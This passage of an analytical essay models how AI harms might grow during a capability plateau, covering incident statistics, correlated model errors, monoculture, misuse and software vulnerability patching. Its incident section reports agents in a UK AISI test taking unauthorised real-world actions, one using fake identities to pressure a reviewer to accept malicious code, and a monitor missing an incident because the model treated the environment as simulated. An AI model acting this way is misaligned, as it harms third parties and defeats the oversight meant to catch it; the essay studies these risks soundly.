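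Open-weight models are harder to fix centrally. Once a firm has downloaded one and built it into a product, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make the firm install it. After a ten-year plateau, many products might still contain the original, much as NHS scanners still ran Windows XP. Firms would have less reason to replace it if newer models were no more capable.

### How far does this apply to a plateau?

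The internet is an imperfect example of a plateau because computers and connections became much faster as it spread, and software companies constantly released new products. New software brought new flaws, but faster processors also sped up encryption, and people threw out many insecure machines simply because they wanted better ones. In an AI plateau, new models would bring fewer new flaws, but people would no longer routinely replace old models.

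It is also unclear whether a standstill would speed up co-invention. Bresnahan (2025), in *Information technology use and economic growth*, argues that useful applications have lagged behind inventions in computing throughout decades of rapid technical progress. A plateau would help users catch up if they fell behind because the technology kept changing, but it would help much less if they fell behind because reorganising is hard. The internet's history doesn't show which explanation is right, because the technology never stood still.

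Weaknesses in AI can also be harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. Once Microsoft knew about the flaw that WannaCry later used, it could write a patch that removed it. Developers often cannot remove a language model's tendency to invent facts or follow malicious instructions in the same way, so some of these weaknesses may still have no fix when a plateau begins. Attackers may also exploit flaws in ordinary software faster than they did in 2017, because AI can now help find them. A hospital might then have much less than 59 days to install a patch.

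## Does total harm rise with use, or do people learn faster?

As more people use a technology, it has more chances to do harm, but people also learn to use it more safely. If AI capability plateaus, total harm could therefore rise or fall. Multiplying the amount of use by the average harm per use shows how fast people would have to learn to keep total harm from rising, provided that failures happen one at a time. If thousands of firms share a model, their failures may all happen at once, and this calculation would then miss much of the danger.

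### The basic sum

The harm AI does in a year is the number of uses, times the chance that a use does harm, times the average severity of that harm:

H(t) = N(t) · h(t) · s

Suppose for now that severity s stays the same and that every adopter uses AI equally often, so the number of uses N(t) follows the logistic curve u(t). Suppose also that the harm rate h(t) falls at a steady rate k, as users develop better habits, firms add checks and suppliers fix their products. Total harm then grows at the rate

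r(1 − u) − k

It rises as long as r(1 − u) is greater than k, and it peaks when use reaches 1 − k/r of its ceiling.

If r is 0.5 a year, which is close to the recent rate among American firms, k is 0.2, and use starts at 5% of its ceiling, total harm peaks after about 6.7 years, when use reaches 60% of that ceiling. Use is then 12 times its starting level and each use is about a quarter as harmful, so total harm is about 3.1 times its starting level. After ten years it is still about 2.4 times that level. If k is 0.5 instead, total harm falls from the start.

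These inputs are illustrative. Only r has much evidence behind it, and that evidence comes from years when models were improving. The table shows how much the results depend on k.

| Learning rate k | Yearly fall in the harm rate | Harm peaks after | Harm at its peak (start = 1) | Harm after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no peak | – | 17.7 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 8.7 years | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 6.7 years | 3.1 | 2.4 |
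| 0.3 | 26% | 5.1 years | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 39% | falls from the start | 1 | 0.1 |

The change in harm also depends on how common use is at the start. If k is again 0.2 and use starts at 25%, roughly the share of American firms that now use AI for anything, harm peaks after three years at only 1.3 times its starting level. After ten years it has fallen by almost half. Most of the growth in harm would therefore come from uses that are still rare when the plateau begins, such as agents that handle money.

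Adopters also tend to use AI more over time. In nine months, existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers nearly quadrupled the amount of text they generated. If uses per adopter grow faster than k, total harm keeps rising even after everyone has adopted. The severity of harm can also change, because a firm that lets an agent pay refunds has more to lose than one that uses a chatbot to write about them.

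A steady k is a simplification, because some learning depends on use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI project that used reasoning models to find unknown failures from the way users responded. Sheahan argues that some failures appear only under the full range of real use. If the harm rate falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative use doubles, then in the early years, when use grows exponentially, total harm falls only if that percentage is above 50. Once use levels off, each doubling takes longer, so learning slows.

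### A century of driving

US road statistics are one of the few long records of both use and harm. The Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives miles driven and deaths for every year up to 2024.

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1961 | 737 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
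| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 3,026 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 3,294 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

Between 1921 and 1972, the death rate per mile fell by about 3% a year, but driving grew by about 6% a year, so yearly deaths quadrupled. Between 1972 and 2024, the death rate fell slightly more slowly, by about 2.5% a year. Yearly deaths still fell by 29%, because driving grew by less than 2% a year. Deaths began to fall mainly because driving grew more slowly, as the formula would predict, not because people learned faster.

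The formula's constant k fits the record less well. From 1961 to 1966, the traffic death rate rose and yearly deaths went up by 40%. Congress passed a national vehicle safety law in 1966, and over the next ten years the rate fell by about 41%, though a fuel shortage and lower speed limits also contributed.

Progress also stopped more recently, for eleven years. The death rate was 1.08 in 2014 and an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a press release from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. This means k was about zero over that period. A society could easily go through a ten-year plateau in AI capability without getting any better at using AI safely.

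The earliest figures are less reliable. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 1923 as the first year in which anyone estimated miles driven, so earlier death rates must have been reconstructed later. In FHWA's table, the death rate doubles between 1904 and 1909. If accurate, this would suggest that a new technology can become more dangerous per use as it reaches inexperienced people.

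Cars are also an optimistic comparison for AI. Much of the fall in the death rate came while manufacturers were adding seat belts, stronger bodies and airbags. In an AI plateau, more of the improvement would have to come from users and from the software around the model. Car crashes mostly happen separately, too, so their harm can simply be added up.

### How often does AI do harm?

Nobody has a comparable series for AI. The best-known count is the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 gave 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. That implies 149 for 2023, but the previous edition had given only 123. People had evidently added older cases since, so the count for the most recent year is probably too low when first published.

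Selective reporting also biases the count of known incidents. Journalists are more likely to write about the first lawyer who cites invented cases than the hundredth, and firms have little reason to publicise mistakes they catch themselves. Greater disclosure can raise the count even if models behave no worse. OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September 2026 and plans to track such behaviour regularly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

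Calculating a harm rate from a count of incidents also requires the number of uses. ChatGPT's users roughly doubled between 2023 and mid-2024, so a 56% rise in reported incidents could mean that the rate of harm fell or that reporters covered a smaller share of failures. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds it well documented that criminals use AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but says that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

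Researchers have better figures for how agents behave in tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

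Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are not a guide to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and a mistake in some of the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

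Anthropic (2026) investigated four earlier incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents, covering six runs, but missed the fourth. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts of many kinds found seven runs in all and nothing else as severe.

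The rate is about one in 23,500 or one in 69 million, depending on which search supplies the denominator. The first figure covers tests in which the model had been told to attack something, while the second includes vast numbers of transcripts in which it had little opportunity to do harm.

OpenAI has published figures on its staff's use of coding agents. Over five months and tens of millions of runs, its monitoring system raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. Many of the alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. The monitor caught every case that employees reported separately, but that comparison can't count cases that both missed.

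| Evidence | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Test runs with unauthorised real-world action | 9 in 43 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 1 in 35 |
| Anthropic, narrow search | Runs that got into real systems, among tests with possible internet access | 6 in 141,000 |
| Anthropic, wide search | The same, among transcripts of many kinds | 7 in 481 million |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Moderate alerts on internal coding runs | about 1,000 in tens of millions |

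These show that h in the formula, the chance that an ordinary use by an ordinary customer does harm, depends greatly on what an agent is allowed to do and what its task is, although none of them measures h. A change in the mix of uses could therefore easily outweigh years of gradual learning.

There is some evidence on k. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If developers could repeat that reduction every year, k would be nearly 1, and total harm would fall at any plausible rate of adoption. But this is one simulated scenario, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly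 less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls.

Those gains came with new models, but they could continue even if capability stops improving. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain much of its improvement, and a developer could retrain a model to behave better without making it more capable. Customers would then have to switch to the retrained version to benefit.

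Harm per use can rise as firms hand over longer tasks, even while each step gets safer. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of doing harm, a task of ten steps has a 0.1% chance and a task of a thousand steps has a chance of nearly 10%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it worked on problems for long periods. OpenAI paused its staff's access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed.

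### When failures arrive together

Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail in a typical year, and almost never more than twenty. If all the firms depend on one model and fail only when it fails, no firm fails in most years, but all 1,000 fail together about once a century. Multiplying the number of firms by the risk gives an average of ten failures a year in both cases.

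Failures can do much more damage when they happen at the same time. A hospital that loses its systems can send patients to its neighbours, but not if they have lost theirs too. If damage grows with the square of the number of firms that fail at once, the average yearly damage is about 90 times higher when they all fail together.

Bales (2025) similarly argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still do more accidental harm, if it runs interconnected systems in which one failure brings down the whole. He also argues that different harms can make each other worse, so that together they do more damage than they would separately. His larger scenario, which ends in a catastrophe for humanity, does not describe a plateau because it assumes that AI rapidly becomes more sophisticated, but his argument about accidents requires only that AI be widely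 used.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 is the clearest recent example. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows machines. The update used 21 input values but the program supplied only 20, which made the machines crash. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million went down, less than 1% of all Windows computers. They included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals, so the disruption was far larger than the percentage suggests.

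CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company had sent the update to all its customers at once. If it had started with a small group, most of the others would probably have avoided the crash. The product had presumably lowered the everyday rate of harm by preventing many separate attacks in the years before the outage, but it also created a new way for many computers to fail at once.

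ChatGPT was partly unavailable for more than ten hours on June 10, 2025. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites, made both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unavailable to many people. A firm that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both, because both relied on Cloudflare.

A plateau could make one kind of widespread failure rarer, because firms would replace their models less often and fewer faulty replacements would reach everyone at once. But the software around the models would still change, and a routine update to an existing product can also cause a widespread failure, as CrowdStrike's did.

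### The same algorithm everywhere

When many organisations rely on one algorithm, they can all make the same wrong decision without noticing, whereas an outage is obvious. Such reliance is called algorithmic monoculture, a name taken from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crop if every field grows the same variety.

Two legal scholars cited in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argued that lenders' methods of judging borrowers had converged before the financial crisis and then failed together when the economy changed. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times, whereas most discussions of monoculture assume that it improves decisions in normal times and worsens them only after a shock.

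In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take its second choice. If both rank the candidates themselves, the second firm can often hire its first choice, because the two rankings may disagree about who is best. When they disagree, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, so an independent ranking is useful.

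The proof shows that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it. Each firm gains by using it, whatever the other does. The result holds only when the algorithm is modestly more accurate than people, since a perfect ranking would pick the two best candidates. During a plateau, an algorithm could stay in that range for years.

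It is unclear how much this matters in larger markets. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the greatest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. It left open how large the loss could be in other models.

In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues warned that every employer or lender could reject the same person because they all used the same algorithm. They also proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that even different AI systems will tend to fail the same people if the systems share training data or an underlying model.

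Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion and warn against relying on a quick analogy with farming. A related argument is that employers would fill about the same number of jobs with or without monoculture. Fewer applicants would get offers under monoculture, but those who did would have more to choose from.

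### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If models from different companies made unrelated mistakes, firms could avoid most of the problem by using a variety of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make related mistakes, using hundreds of models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

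| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues took these factors into account. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection.

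*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

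*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement between models is too much depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the rest right, that figure rises to 76%, even if their mistakes on the harder questions are independent. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking only at shared mistakes, though both people and models are probably more likely to choose some wrong answers than others.

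When a firm relies on several models and two of them make the same mistake, neither will catch it, whatever the cause. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading weaker models overstated their accuracy because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Anthropic found a related weakness in its safety monitoring. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

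Agents can also affect each other directly. During AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. One run therefore made problems in another more likely, and the basic sum leaves out this effect.

### What variety can still achieve

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs. Each firm used a language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms used the same model with the same job description, they would all interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random, the figure fell to about 20%. If each firm instead chose its interviewees independently at random, it would be 0.3% (0.75²⁰).

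Using different models therefore achieved much of what independent decisions would have, despite the correlated errors. The remaining 20% may not all be failures, because some applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

Arguably, a plateau would make AI less fragile. If the best models stopped improving, competitors and open-weight models would catch up, and no single supplier would have a decisive lead. Firms could choose among many similar products and keep one as a backup. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews research finding that models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about individual cases. Firms would therefore not always have to give up accuracy to get variety.

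But more products may bring less variety than they seem to. If competitors catch up by training small models to imitate the leader's, they may copy its mistakes as well. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that models' errors become more alike as the models become more accurate, so suppliers could become more similar in both quality and mistakes. Customers who see little difference in quality may all choose the cheapest supplier.

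A second AI supplier probably protects a firm better against outages than against mistakes that both models make. A backup model that makes all the same mistakes as the first can still keep a call centre open during an outage, provided the two don't depend on the same cloud or network company. To guard against bad judgement, a firm needs a model or a person that gets different cases wrong, and it has to test whether the errors differ. Such tests would stay valid for longer in a plateau because the models would change less often.

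### Why financial regulators worry

When a fund sells shares in a falling market, the price drops further, and other funds may have to sell as well. If many funds rely on similar models, they may all start selling at once. Goemans and colleagues give financial markets as an example of where interactions among many agents could turn one failure into a cascade.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend too cheaply, and that trading systems built on similar models could make a crisis worse by behaving alike. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and another British regulator, the three most common suppliers made up 44% of the outside model providers that financial firms named.

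In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, reported that authorities' efforts to monitor AI use were still at an early stage. The regulators' warnings describe how a crisis could happen and are not evidence that shared AI models have caused one. But if regulators don't know which firms rely on which models, they may discover a dangerous dependence on one model only when that model fails.

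### How dependence makes failures worse

A fault does more damage when people have no other way to do the work. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, argue that companies add to society's exposure just by spreading a technology, and that customers' dependence on it becomes a background condition for later failures. During a plateau, this dependence could grow every year even if the models don't change.

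It deepens partly because firms respond sensibly to better reliability. Suppose an AI ordering system fails once a year, and each failure costs a firm £100,000, or £10,000 if staff can take orders by hand. Keeping trained staff and paper forms ready costs £50,000 a year, but this fallback saves £90,000 a year, so the firm keeps it.

If the system improves and fails only once every five years, the fallback saves £18,000 a year, less than the £50,000 it costs, so the firm gives it up. Failures now happen a fifth as often but are ten times as costly, so the average yearly loss doubles from £10,000 to £20,000. The firm is still better off because it no longer pays for the fallback. In the basic sum, h has fallen but s has risen by more.

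Going without a fallback looks worse once other firms do the same. A manager may count on competitors or temporary workers to help during an outage, but in a failure that hits many firms at once, everyone needs that help. A fallback also protects a firm's customers and suppliers, who do not pay for it, just as a hospital's security fix protects others who do not pay for it. Firms will therefore tend to keep too few fallbacks.

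Giving up a fallback is also easier than restoring it. A firm might stop practising the manual procedure, then reassign the people who know it, then take on more orders than people could process by hand. Each step would look safe after years without a serious failure. To restore the fallback, the firm would have to hire staff and teach them skills that its workforce had lost.

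## Who could misuse a capability that stays the same but becomes cheap and open?

Accidental harm grows with the amount of use, but deliberate harm can grow even if honest people use AI no more than before. If capability plateaued, the worst attack AI could help someone carry out would stay about the same, but more people could get that help because prices would fall and open-weight models would catch up with the best closed ones.

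Suppose, using a made-up rate, that one person in a million would use a certain capability to attack others. If 10,000 people have access to it, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 1%. With a million people the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is nearly 100%. Most attacks also take money, materials or other skills, so access alone does not make someone dangerous.

### A head start that runs out

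In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argues that governments can track whoever is training the most powerful models, because that always takes the largest computing clusters. Keeping a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of everyone's hands is much harder, in Toner's view, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear controls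 were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for lasting controls on AI that terrorists could misuse. They want governments to track advanced chips, developers to guard model weights, and safeguards that stop models from helping attackers. Toner treats these measures as ways to gain time, but doesn't reject them, and favours delaying the open release of dangerous capabilities.

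In a plateau, dangerous capabilities would stop advancing, and the last buffer before open-weight models caught up would begin when progress stopped. If open-weight developers kept to their recent lag, this buffer would last four to seven months, plus any time the leading company had held its model back before release.

Toner worries that AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once. A plateau would remove that worry, but defenders would also lose an advantage. While frontier models are improving, defenders with early access can use a better model than most attackers have. Once progress stops, attackers eventually get the same model. They may also find new techniques that make it more effective at hacking, since a plateau still allows gains that don't come from the model itself.

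### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for finding useful things to do while capability stands still. It traces a chain from the development of a capability, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and then a wider impact. Most AI safety rules act on development and diffusion, while adaptation acts later in the chain. People can avoid harmful use by making it harder or more expensive, defend against it so that it fails, or remedy the damage when it succeeds.

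One example is spear phishing, sending a fraudulent message tailored to one person. A criminal could use AI to write such messages to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to get into its systems. To prevent the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can credibly threaten punishment.

The company can defend against the messages that still arrive by training its staff and installing software that flags suspicious emails. It can also limit access to sensitive files to very few people and require a colleague's approval to open them.

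The criminal might get the files anyway and sell them to a foreign state that wants to copy a weapon. If the company has kept false documents among the real ones, the buyer cannot trust what it bought. The government can also make it less attractive for the company's engineers to work for the buyer, since documents are often of little use without people who know how to apply them.

No single step has to work very well. If each of the three stops half of the attempts that reach it, only one attempt in eight does its full damage. But some defences weaken as attempts get cheaper. If employees fall for one deceptive message in a hundred, sending ten thousand messages instead of a hundred raises the average number of successes from one to a hundred. A rule that nobody can open the files alone holds up much better, because an attacker has to deceive more than one employee. Bernardi and colleagues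 present their measures as illustrations and don't rank them, but a plateau gives a reason to prefer those that still work when attempts multiply.

### Could defenders run out of flaws to fix?

The most hopeful case for defence concerns software. In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could put months of expert work into finding one flaw, while defenders had to find them all. Finding flaws cheaply reduces that advantage. Mozilla's engineers also judged that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw they had seen, and they concluded that "the defects are finite".

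A plateau would strengthen this argument, because a model of fixed skill can find only a limited set of flaws in a given program. Suppose it can find 100 flaws, and each scan has a 30% chance of catching each one. If developers fix whatever turns up, about three will be left after ten scans and probably none after twenty. Flaws the model can't find will remain, but an attacker with the same model can't find them either.

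Some flaws are much harder to find than others. If each scan has only a 1% chance of catching a flaw, there is an 82% chance that twenty scans will all miss it. If a thousand attackers then scan the program once each, at least one will almost certainly find it. As a capability spreads, defenders have to match the combined effort of everyone searching for flaws. Falling prices help them do so, since one company's scans can protect all of its users.

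One recent test suggests that models are still far from finding all the flaws in common software. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo, a security company, had three leading models search the same three open-source projects. The models found 121 distinct potential issues. All three models found one of these, two models found each of another 20, and only one model found each of the remaining 100. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey missed from how many it recorded only once or twice. Applying their standard formula to Echo's counts gives a total of about 290 issues, so the three models together would have missed more than half. This estimate is rough, and it is too high if each model specialises in different kinds of flaw.

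OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later identified another 81 flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). It could have found them because it is more skilled than the earlier model, because a second search always finds something, or because Mozilla had added code in the meantime. If AI capability stood still, only the first of these would stop leading to new discoveries.

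New code matters most in the long run. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the number of hidden flaws in a system, U. Leaving out flaws that vanish when developers rewrite or retire old code, the equation is

dU/dt = η − λU

where η is the number of new flaws a year and λ is the rate of discovery. With no new flaws, the pool eventually empties. Otherwise it settles at η/λ. If developers add 100 flaws a year and λ is 0.5, the pool settles at 200. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, it settles at 20. But if AI also leads firms to write ten times as much code of the same quality, they are back at 200. Mozilla adds a warning that code written with AI could become too complex for people to understand, in which case flaws might multiply faster than anyone could find them.

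### Finding is now easier than fixing

Finding a software flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in roughly a month. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

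Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. They found 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

By November 2, Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. It had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had fixed 629, or about one in eight of those reported. These figures come from Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), which checks a harsher account, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes and called the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck used a narrower category of fixes and sells vulnerability data. Neither count includes fixes that companies such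 as Microsoft made to their own products.

Even on the higher count, maintainers fixed only about 90 flaws a month. At that pace, fixing the other 4,458 would take about four years, even if nobody reported any more. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that volunteers who handle security reports for a large group of JavaScript projects stopped work from September 17 to October 6 and still published a record 34 vulnerabilities that month.

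Security work has also grown for paid teams. Firefox engineers spend 27% of their effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. But firms that own their code can patch it quickly. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. If capability plateaus, reports of vulnerabilities in old code should eventually slow down, giving maintainers a chance to catch up.

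### Days to attack, months to patch

Attackers now exploit flaws much faster than most organisations patch them. Rapid7, a security company, found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026. In the same data, 71% of exploitation began within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The studies cover different sets of flaws, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

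Attackers ignore most flaws, however. By July 2026, they had exploited only about 1% of those that AI had discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Most criminals have not taken up AI for their attacks either. It appeared in just 8% of the incidents that Rapid7 tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). These figures are reassuring about 2026 but less so about a plateau in capability, because criminals adopt technology gradually too, and most of them may not have adopted AI yet simply because it is early.

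Security fixes can help attackers, because open-source developers often publish a fix before users receive it, and the fix shows where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an open-weight model could use these fixes to attack browsers. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, broke into all six Firefox releases tested, the fastest in 12 hours. Each success cost about $1,000, not counting the much larger amount spent on setting up the experiment. Attempts on Google's Chrome failed after similar total spending. Both browsers now ship updates every week, but that may still be too slow, so Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them.

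In the theoretical model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected number of successful attacks stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws. Speeding up only one of the two therefore does not protect a defender in the long run. Another theoretical model, in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), shows that if AI speeds up attack and defence equally, the number of open flaws stays the same in the long run, but successful attacks become more frequent. If everything happens four times as fast, there are four times as many successful attacks a month.

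The Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain overall. Of the UK government's two slow-progress scenarios, one assumes that attackers will gain and the other that defenders will. Ten years of searching for flaws at a fixed level of skill probably favours defenders when the target is a browser, because its maker can update nearly every user within days. It favours attackers when the target is a hospital scanner that nobody updates, because they can keep using the same flaw until the hospital throws the machine away.

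### When the flaw is in the mathematics

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company to weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves, because they lie in the mathematics and not in any one program. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. They told the US government before the announcement and are withholding their methods.

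A programmer can fix an ordinary flaw by changing a few lines of code, but when the mathematics behind a cryptographic algorithm is weak, everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. Two computers can switch only if both support the new one. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but have brought that forward to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed the government's call for a faster switch. Smaller organisations, with older equipment and fewer engineers, are likely to take longer.

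The companies deliberately created an adaptation buffer by testing the models before release and restricting the results. Nobody outside the companies can say how long it will last. Other researchers know from the announcement that there is something to find, though the companies argue that adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. If progress stopped today, other developers could take a year or more to match the unreleased models, but many organisations would need longer to switch. If the weaknesses affect encryption, attackers could also later read messages they had already recorded, and switching would not prevent this.

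In the long run, a plateau may help defenders most in cryptography. Cryptographers trust a system once it has survived many attempts to break it. If years of attacks using the best models failed to break the new standards, and no better models appeared, there would be good reason to think that attackers with the same models would fail too.

### Biology has no quick patch

In a 2025 report quoted by Toner, OpenAI judged that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun. Developers base such judgements on tests, which cannot show how many people would try to create a biological threat or how many would succeed. Creating one still takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

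AI companies' safeguards work only while people use the companies' servers. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that someone who runs a capable model on local hardware escapes the companies' monitoring. Bernardi and colleagues note that removing knowledge of viruses from models would also hinder students and scientists who fight disease. Both problems are reasons to put more of the defence outside the model.

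Screening DNA orders is one safeguard that works whichever AI model a customer has used. Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer wants and who the customer is, and President Biden's executive order on AI included rules for this. However, a customer can avoid the check by using a supplier that doesn't screen.

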